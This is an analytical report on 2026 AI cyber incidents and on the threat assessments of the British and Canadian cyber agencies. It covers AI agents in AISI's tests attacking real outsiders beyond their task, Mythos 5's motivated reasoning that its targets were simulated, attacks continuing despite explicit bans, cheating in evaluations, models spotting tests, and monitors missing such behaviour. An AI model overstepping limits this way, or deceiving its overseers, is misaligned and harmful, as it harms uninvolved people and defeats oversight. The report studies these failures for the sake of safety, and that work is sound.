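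AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend, did not need to be told. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day.

### What the agents understood

In August AISI could not tell when an agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Better information might have stopped it if it sincerely believed this, but if it carried on despite good evidence that they were real, the fault lay deeper in its training.

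Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. The AISI researchers took Mythos 5's record up to just before it submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as happens in long runs. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it questions about the maintainer.

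After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban in July would probably have helped, but AISI could not have relied on it.

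Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

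The replays can't establish what the model believed in July, because they were simulations and the model would have been right to suspect so. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Still, ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the difference between Mythos 5's answers and its actions.

Anthropic reached a similar view. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company's assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty. The two teams shared findings while they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

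### From one case to a rate

This case is documented well enough to prove that agents can behave this way. AISI has the agents' transcripts, GitHub confirmed that the agents broke its rules, and Reuters checked the student's account against archived messages and emails. The case does not establish how often agents behave this way, because the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems. That is about one in 120 million, compared with roughly one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. Neither rate measures the risk in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to reach a real target,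 while AISI had given its agents a hard task, an open connection and no filters. The count also depends on how well people search, as Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four cases.

Järviniemi and colleagues obtained more comparable rates by testing eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

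| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
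| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These results make it unlikely that the July attack was a freak event. They also suggest that a low rate can be misleading. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks large, but output from Anthropic's newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5's output did so in only 2% of runs. The improvement may reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output described the results from its tools as fabricated. It might have been more careful with real results, although its attacks broke the rules of the task either way.

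### The response, from alert to restart

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They had shut down every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

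Over the following days they reviewed all 122 runs, containing more than 212,000 messages, using automated scans and expert reading. AISI told GitHub before going public, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted others affected. It published its account on 4 August and began to scan about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's hacking law, and got no immediate answer.

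It is unclear when the NCSC learned of the incident. AISI's August post directs organisations to the NCSC's guidance and free Early Warning service, but does not mention a briefing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and several of its teams spent the next two months improving security with the NCSC's support, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

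On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had made the three changes it promised in August:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify a connection for each evaluation instead of granting one by default, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** New monitoring watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
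- **Test design.** Staff plan on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check beforehand that the intended solution works.

The limits on internet access are probably the most valuable, because they work regardless of the model's reasoning. Monitoring is easier to fool. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that, in a separate incident, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI described the work up to October as a first phase.

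In August AISI said it intended to work with METR, the non-profit that also measures models' time horizons, on an independent investigation. The resulting review seems not to have been published, and the November paper by Järviniemi and colleagues still describes AISI as sharing transcripts with METR for that purpose. METR has already published a review of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but BetaKit reported that OpenAI gave METR access to the full data for only two days, and the AISI review will be more useful if METR gets longer access.

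### Was AISI careless?

The day after AISI's disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). By AISI's own account, staff misconfigured the task, set no explicit limits and gave powerful hacking agents an open connection that nobody was watching live. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inside a test doesn't mean a model will attack outside targets, but the finding was a good reason to check what else the agents could reach.

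AISI had already defended itself in the incident report, writing that the agents' actions were "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" before developers deploy more capable models widely. It said that open internet access and disabled filters were common in such tests, that the public could not get the models in that form, and that its own procedures had caught the problem. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic avoided blaming the institute and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

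The defence is convincing for testing without the filters, since a test with them on would have measured the filters as much as the model. It is weaker for the internet connection. AISI was comparing two ranges when it discovered the deception by accident, and the deception affected people who had not agreed to take part. Its researchers later reproduced the behaviour in simulations that put nobody at risk.

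As models get better at recognising simulations, their behaviour in them becomes weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere. This partly supports AISI, and the July incident is valuable partly because the targets were real. It might justify a closely watched test on the open internet, with strict limits on whom an agent could contact. AISI's arrangements in July fell well short of that, so the charge of carelessness seems fair. Its quick shutdown and frank report count in its favour, and other testers can learn from the report.

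### The attempt on Library and Archives Canada

The Canadian case is much less certain. On 30 September 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity, reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) reports that the agents sent 899 requests to the site's collection search, related to records of Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack code that probed for weaknesses. Transluce said the attempt failed.

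Nobody has established who ran the agents or what their instructions were, so there is no proof that the episode was part of a test. An obvious explanation is that somebody gave an agent a harmless research task and it tried to force its way past an obstacle, which would resemble the AISI incident on a much smaller scale. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that Transluce saw similarities to other activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but said it could not confidently attribute this attempt. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

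Transluce told the government on 28 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded the next day with its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026), saying it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. CSE added that public websites routinely receive requests of this kind. That reasonably answers the question of damage, since 13 failed probes are trivial for a national government. It doesn't address whether an agent had started hacking without being told to, which would be worth knowing even if the attempt was feeble. The statement also doesn't mention whether officials had noticed anything before Transluce contacted them, more than three months after the second attempt.

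Press coverage of the case mentions no response from CAISI. The case was clearly relevant to the institute, whose government projects include research on the risks of autonomous agents. Its guidance on containing agents came out later in the year, though the researchers may well have begun that work before the case became public. In BetaKit's *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?* (2026), Jesse Cole criticised the wider government for promoting AI while offering little on safety beyond voluntary measures and talk of cooperation.

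Two months later, the federal government disclosed a more serious problem. It had detected malicious actors using AI tools to carry out unauthorised activity on its networks, and warned that it might take public websites offline, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). People were misusing AI to break in, which is closer to the threats CSE has dealt with for decades. The intrusion is not evidence of who sent the requests to Library and Archives Canada.

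## Threat assessments published by the cyber agencies

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an incident, such as the attempt on Library and Archives Canada, is part of a pattern. The cyber agencies are better placed to judge. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*), and its parent agency collects intelligence on the attackers. The NCSC publishes some of its conclusions as threat assessments, which usually look two or three years ahead.

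### Secret sources and fixed probability words

NCSC analysts base their judgements on classified intelligence, companies' knowledge, academic research and public material, according to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. They follow the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which leads intelligence assessment across the British government. Because readers interpret words such as "probably" differently, PHIA ties seven terms for likelihood to approximate ranges of probability.

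| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The analysts use "realistic possibility" for something they think will probably not happen, which a casual reader could miss. Such terms also don't indicate the quality of the evidence, so one "likely" judgement might rest on ten good sources and another on a single doubtful one.

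In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. Pat McFadden, who presented the document, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The published text contains only the judgements and the reasoning behind them, and describes no incidents, so readers cannot check the sources. The evidence might have been an intercepted conversation between hackers, a security company's report or a public article. Publishing an intercepted conversation would have warned the hackers to change how they communicate.

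### Scoring the 2025 forecasts

Readers can compare the forecasts with later events, but any comparison made in December 2026 is provisional because the NCSC did not specify whether "to 2027" meant the beginning or the end of that year.

| Forecast from May 2025 | NCSC's term | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools will help attackers exploit known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes | Almost certain | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none using new weaknesses |
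| Skilled criminals will focus on getting round safeguards on AI models and commercial tools for testing security | Highly likely | Attackers repurposed security-testing software and ran it with open models or illegally resold access |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | AI agents managed them in tests; the real attacks the NCSC reported were simpler |

The first forecast still looked doubtful in September. Software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That rise came in the autumn, and by 24 November organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents look for ways into a network (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven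 attacks*). This matches the forecast well but not exactly, because the NCSC's examples of weaknesses included forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which a security update would not necessarily fix.

The total number of serious incidents is a poor measure of AI's effect. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, compared with 204 in its previous annual review. The definitions may have changed, and the later count ends just before the rise. Still, it would have been wrong to read the 2025 forecast as a promise of more serious attacks every year.

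The NCSC's second forecast was largely accurate. Security staff originally used these frameworks for red-teaming, but criminals and state-sponsored groups have both adopted the most prominent one, Artex, according to an FBI warning that Martin cites. The NCSC was less accurate about safeguards, because attackers who use a cheap open model have few safeguards to bypass.

Whether the third forecast is right depends on what the NCSC meant by "development". It wrote that the development of fully automated advanced attacks was unlikely and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Zero Energy result comes close to disproving this if the NCSC meant that nobody would build a system capable of such an attack, but the forecast may still be right if it meant that attackers would not use one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, but in most of that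 summer's escapes from tests, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. With the middle of each range as the probability, the scores are:

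- known flaws: (0.975 − 1)² ≈ 0.001
- repurposed tools: (0.85 − 1)² ≈ 0.02
- full automation: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happened, or (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it did not.

The average is 0.17 on the harsher reading and 0.04 on the more lenient one. Both are better than guessing, but three hand-picked forecasts cannot show how reliable the NCSC is. Some of its forecasts were also easy. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly", and one of these, that AI will continue to make parts of an intrusion more efficient, would have been hard to prove wrong.

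The public may never learn whether some other forecasts were right. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists. A foreign intelligence service that succeeded would keep it secret, and GCHQ might also keep it secret if it found out.

### The NCSC's judgements to 2028

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts in the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028 and draws on the same mixture of secret and open sources. Its Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026, also gives judgements about the threat from AI up to 2028:

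- It is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays.
- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.
- AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

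The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China already intends to use AI against British infrastructure, and considers China the state best placed to do so. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He gave this warning because AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, though he said it had not produced new kinds of attack.

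ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the Annual Review likewise considers AI more likely to improve existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. But in the week before publication, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language used by about 70% of websites. New flaws may cause much of the damage even if few attacks use them.

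Public accounts of these judgements tend to omit the probabilities. "Highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that no such ransomware attack happens, but the headline on the NCSC's own press release described Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years. Whether the forecast is judged correct in 2028 will also depend on what counts as AI-powered. Counting any malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help would set a much lower bar than counting only malware that consults a model as it spreads.

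In June, the NCSC thought attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech by Horne. The autumn's attacks may be an early version of this.

### The Cyber Centre's assessments

Canada's main equivalent is the National Cyber Threat Assessment. The 2025–2026 edition came out in October 2024, well before models could complete an attack on a simulated company network. The Cyber Centre uses its own probability terms, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", with "roughly even chance" in the middle. The British scale has no term for an even chance, because 50% falls in the gap between "realistic possibility" and "likely".

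In June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) summarised its judgement, made in that assessment and in a separate outlook on ransomware to 2027, that AI was lowering the barriers to cyber attack. It described attackers using AI to impersonate people more convincingly, combine several small weaknesses into one attack, and attempt attacks beyond their own skills. In a later advisory on frontier AI, it warned that models could shorten the time defenders have to respond, in some cases from days or weeks to hours.

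The evidence for lower barriers is mixed. The Canadian government has since detected attackers using AI tools on its own networks, which confirms the threat but does not show that the attackers were unskilled. In November, the NCSC found that the new frameworks made attackers faster and more thorough and lowered their operating costs, but gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks may still help beginners, because matching a typical attacker would be a large improvement for someone who previously could not break in at all.

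The NCSC now wants organisations to fix some systems within hours, which supports the Cyber Centre's warning about a timescale of hours. The two agencies share intelligence and may have relied on the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. The Cyber Centre's June summary states most of its claims without a probability, so those claims cannot be given a Brier score.

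### The Five Eyes call of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) called a rare joint statement. They addressed it to senior leaders, arguing that cyber risk is no longer a purely technical matter. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months, "not years", BetaKit reported. They asked leaders to get the basics right, give their security chiefs authority and prepare to contain the breaches they considered inevitable. They also encouraged organisations to use AI for defence, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*.

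The Cyber Centre published its own statement two days later, with more practical advice. It asked organisations to install security fixes promptly, disconnect systems that do not need internet access, replace unsupported ones, and separate important ones so that an intruder cannot easily move between them. It also warned of internal risks, such as staff putting sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. The centre said it was taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it had some contact with a developer's restricted work as well as its allies' reports.

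The agencies' forecast of a transformation within months was about right, although the first visible change was in defence. The record number of security fixes came over the summer, and attacks began to rise markedly about three months after the statement. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because the agencies had not said how large a change would count as a transformation.

### From the Zero Energy result to public advice

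AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network. The same day, the NCSC published a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, explaining what organisations should do about it.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the result from one simulated company a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC also judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. It was most concerned about companies that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable.

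"Possible" is not on the PHIA scale, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The vague wording probably reflects real uncertainty, because one network without defenders cannot support a precise estimate for the whole country. But a company director who knew the scale might read the phrase as more precise than it is.

The NCSC also forecast that open-weight models would likely have comparable abilities during 2027. This follows from AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so open-weight models would match it between March and May 2027, and the NCSC's forecast allows for a longer delay. The forecast assumes that the gap will stay roughly the same.

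The advice itself was mostly familiar. The NCSC told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and gave them three priorities:

1. Disconnect anything that does not need the internet, and fix what remains within hours.
2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff cannot scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that someone may already have broken into them.
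3. Strengthen everything else, for example with passkeys, tested backups and practice at responding to an incident.

Zero Energy offers only limited support for prioritising internet-facing systems, because a configuration error let the models bypass the company's outer machines. Real incidents provide stronger support. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a public-facing application, phishing, a misused account or a remote service. The test made the advice urgent, but the NCSC probably based its order of priorities on years of helping victims.

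### What models can do and what attackers do

AISI's tests and the NCSC's reports both indicate that attacks are becoming cheaper and faster, and that AI agents are, for now, easy to notice. The NCSC described the autumn's attacks as noisy, and Irregular's tests showed little improvement in GPT-6 Astra's ability to avoid detection. But victims can report only the attacks they discover. If some AI agents were already working quietly, the NCSC's incident reports would tend to miss them and include mostly noisy attacks.

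The biggest disagreement is over novelty. The models did original research on Zero Energy, but the attackers the NCSC described in November used cheap models to find familiar mistakes. Both can be true, because an attacker who can get in through a forgotten key has no reason to do original research. Laboratory tests measure the most a model can do under favourable conditions, while criminals usually choose the easiest method that works.

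Real attacks may therefore lag behind model capabilities. Mythos Preview completed a simulated company attack in April, and the marked rise in real attacks began in September. That five-month gap is close to the one AISI estimated between closed and open models, and the NCSC named cheap open models as one cause of the rise. This is only one case, so the timing could be a coincidence, or the new attack frameworks may have contributed more to the rise than the models did. If the delay is real, tests such as Zero Energy give defenders a few months' notice, which is a good reason to publish the results quickly.

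### Do the agencies gain from their warnings?

A cyber agency that warns of a growing threat can expect more attention and authority, and often more money. Weeks after the NCSC's Annual Review, the British government had set aside £500 million for purposes that included AI-powered cyber defences. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, an AI defence system for government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency has also warned of a growing threat for years. In January 2024, it thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years.

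There is good evidence against this suspicion. The NCSC has published findings that make the threat sound less exotic, including that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw this autumn. In September its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, wrote that AI-run defence was not ready for organisations to rely on, even though the agency is building such a system. The most questionable of its 2025 forecasts, that full automation was unlikely, erred towards reassurance. Much of its advice is for other organisations to spend money on their own ordinary maintenance, which does not fund GCHQ.

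A false alarm would also do less harm than a missed attack. If a hospital replaces an old server and no AI agent ever attacks it, the hospital still has a safer server. But the same reasoning can justify almost any warning, and it leaves out what else the hospital could have bought with the money. A successful warning also looks wrong afterwards, because the attack it predicted never happens.

The agencies could address much of the suspicion about their threat assessments by publishing how accurate their forecasts were once the forecast period ends, including the ones they got wrong. They would have to define in advance what would make a forecast correct, such as a given number of AI-assisted incidents by a given date. They could do this without revealing their sources, and readers who cannot examine the evidence could still check the agencies' track record.

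## Has the focus on security narrowed public AI research?

Some critics think public research now neglects the AI harms that worry them more than cyber attacks, such as discrimination, exploited workers and decisions that nobody can challenge. AISI is their main British example, because ministers said when they renamed it in February 2025 that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### What the critics think is lost

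The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve the public good, objected immediately. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he also said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Everyday systems can cause the harms he described without any attacker. For example, a benefits office's biased fraud detector can accuse innocent families even if the office's network is secure.

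Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact was more concerned about public accountability. He told The Independent that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the new focus without mentioning bias. She feared that AISI would give frontier models "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and so help to clear them for military use too early. She wanted safety evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. On this view, the new focus could produce poor security research as well as less research on other subjects. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so a low standard in defence could spread to infrastructure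 that everyone uses.

Some critics also object to AISI's earlier focus on safety, so restoring its old name would not answer them. Tech Policy Press's *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that campaigns for "safe AI" can themselves distract from the way companies extract data and exploit labour. Activists may gain a say over audits and tests but not over whether a system should exist.

### The securitisation argument

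Academics use "securitisation" to mean treating a public question as a matter of national security. In the classic theory, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998, an issue becomes a security matter when people persuade others that it is an existential threat and requires extraordinary measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied the idea to 25 public statements about AI in the United States.

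The theory fits AISI only in part. Kyle presented AI as a threat to national security, but no extraordinary measures followed, and AISI gained no legal powers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, concedes that the theory is better at explaining why AI reached the security agenda than what institutions then do about it.

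Another version of the theory, associated with Didier Bigo, looks at routines instead of speeches. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) uses it to argue that current tests and alignment methods cannot deliver the safety they promise, and that organisations make up for this with routines that manage people's unease. AISI has partly answered this criticism by saying since 2024 that its tests are not comprehensive and it does not declare any system safe. But a minister who cites AISI's work to reassure the public may leave out that warning.

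The academic criticism most specific to the renaming is Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rated six systems of AI governance on six criteria from political theory. Rost rated AISI "strained" on whether people can challenge those who have power over them, partly because the renaming removed subjects that matter to civil society groups and so gave them less opportunity to object. Rost also rated AISI "strained" on legitimacy, since ministers had created it without legislation and then changed its mandate.

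However, Rost rated AISI's accountability "adequate" because it publishes reports and tools, while the AI companies' voluntary commitments were rated "failing". AISI's own "failing" grade was for its inability to make a company change or withhold a model, a weakness it also had under its old name. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, and other analysts might disagree about the borderline cases.

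### The government's defence

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, supported Kyle's assurance that its work "won't change", saying that its focus "from the start has been on security".

Some outsiders agreed. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* reported that Britain had changed the name "without significantly changing its priorities". It suggested that "security" might have been the better name all along, since both malicious use and loss of control threaten national security. Bhatti criticised the renaming in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* but also saw continuity, complaining that AISI was "doubling down" on an already narrow concern with risk when it could have helped people use AI well.

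Hogarth's claim is too strong. DSIT's founding paper put both safety and security in scope, and Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, promised that AISI would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Fortune (2025) pointed out that AISI had even invited grant applications on social harms. AISI gave a more accurate account in 2024, when it wrote in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that it had so far focused on how models could be misused or "cause inadvertent harm".

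The stronger part of the defence is that other bodies deal with bias. Discrimination usually happens when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing job applicants, and a regulator, unlike AISI, can take action against that employer. In his letter to the science committee, Kyle (2025) also named two of his department's programmes, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

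But many products rely on the same few models. If a model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, every careers app built on it might do the same, and a regulator investigating one app could miss the common cause. Kyle described the first programme as supporting ways to reduce bias and the second as a means of adopting AI responsibly, but he did not say that either would test frontier models before release. AISI has unusual access to such models, so the government gave up an opportunity that the other bodies may not be able to replace.

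### The bias experiment of 2024

AISI had already run such a test. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed.

In the example the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) published, the teenager liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. It usually recommended that the less affluent teenager become a historian. AISI may have chosen a striking example, so the typical gap could be smaller. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes.

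AISI planned to follow this work with research on "psychological and epistemic impacts", or how AI affects people's wellbeing and beliefs. By October 2024, the description of its work on society covered manipulation and unsafe advice but did not mention bias. AISI had therefore begun to move away from bias a year before the renaming, when the Conservatives were still in office. The renaming turned this change of priorities into a public exclusion, which would make it harder for staff to return to the subject.

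### AISI's output before and after

AISI published a full research agenda in May 2025, three months after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Their short descriptions do not mention bias or privacy, which were both in the founding paper. But societal resilience was new in 2025, and it includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, a subject missing from the founding paper's test priorities.

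That summer AISI described a new team for this work. *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first priorities as overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in the financial system. Of these, only fraud necessarily involves a criminal. The team was also interested in education, health care and justice, all areas where the Ada Lovelace Institute might look for everyday harms.

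The AI Security Institute's blog listed 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, which give a rough measure of the balance between subjects. The table puts each post under one subject, based on its title and summary.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Crime, chemistry and biology | 0 | 5 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 6 |
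| Loss of control, including misaligned models and ways to monitor them | 2 | 17 |
| People and society | 2 | 8 |
| General methods, tools and news about the institute | 19 | 27 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Posts on people and society rose from 8% of the total to 11%, but without the table's last row they fell from two in six (33%) to eight in 45 (18%). Six posts are too few to establish a trend, and some of the classifications are debatable. Research on society probably did not collapse, since AISI published about two posts on the subject in the year before the renaming and eight in the 20 months after it.

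Posts about people and society may have declined more recently, as none of the 18 posts after 8 June 2026 is on that subject. If the 72 later posts were in random order, they would end with a gap like this about 9% of the time. AISI also spent much of that period dealing with its July incident.

The table provides little evidence about research on bias. No title in either period mentions bias, but AISI published the careers experiment under the title "Our approach to evaluations", so a later post could contain a similar study without mentioning it in the title. The count also leaves out research that AISI keeps secret, and it counts a short announcement the same as a year-long experiment.

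Several of AISI's later projects fit the security label poorly. On 4 December 2025, *Science* published AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. Foreign propagandists could use the findings, but so could advertisers and political parties. AISI had also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, which comes close to the questions about speech that ministers had ruled out. In 2026 it published work on models that tell users what they want to hear, and on whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. A pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit tested whether AI makes workers more productive.

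These projects contradict the Center for AI Policy's prediction, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, that AISI would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". They do less to satisfy the critics who care about labour, because a productivity study can show an employer how much more work an employee could do with AI, but not who will gain from it.

Excluding bias also looks rather arbitrary beside this work. The 2025 agenda includes a plan to study whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers helps or harms users. If AISI compared the advice given to richer and poorer users, it would repeat its 2024 bias experiment.

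### Where the grants went

AISI's grants suggest that its outside funding moved mainly towards loss of control. Before the renaming, its largest open programme funded "systemic" safety, meaning work on the sectors that adopt AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a first phase of £4 million for about 20 projects. Seven weeks after the renaming, AISI awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Ministers thus kept the earlier promise, although the applicants had responded to a call issued before the renaming.

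The later Alignment Project attracted £27 million for 60 projects, almost seven times as much as the systemic programme's first phase. Companies, charities and other governments supplied part of that money, so the comparison overstates the change in AISI's own spending. Still, a narrow focus on spies and criminals would not explain this growth in alignment research.

### Why a shift would not implicate GCHQ

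Even if AISI had stopped all research on society in February 2025, the timing would not show that GCHQ was responsible. GCHQ's director had joined the advisory board by September 2023, two months before DSIT listed bias among AISI's subjects. Evidently, AISI could have a broad remit at that point with the director on the board.

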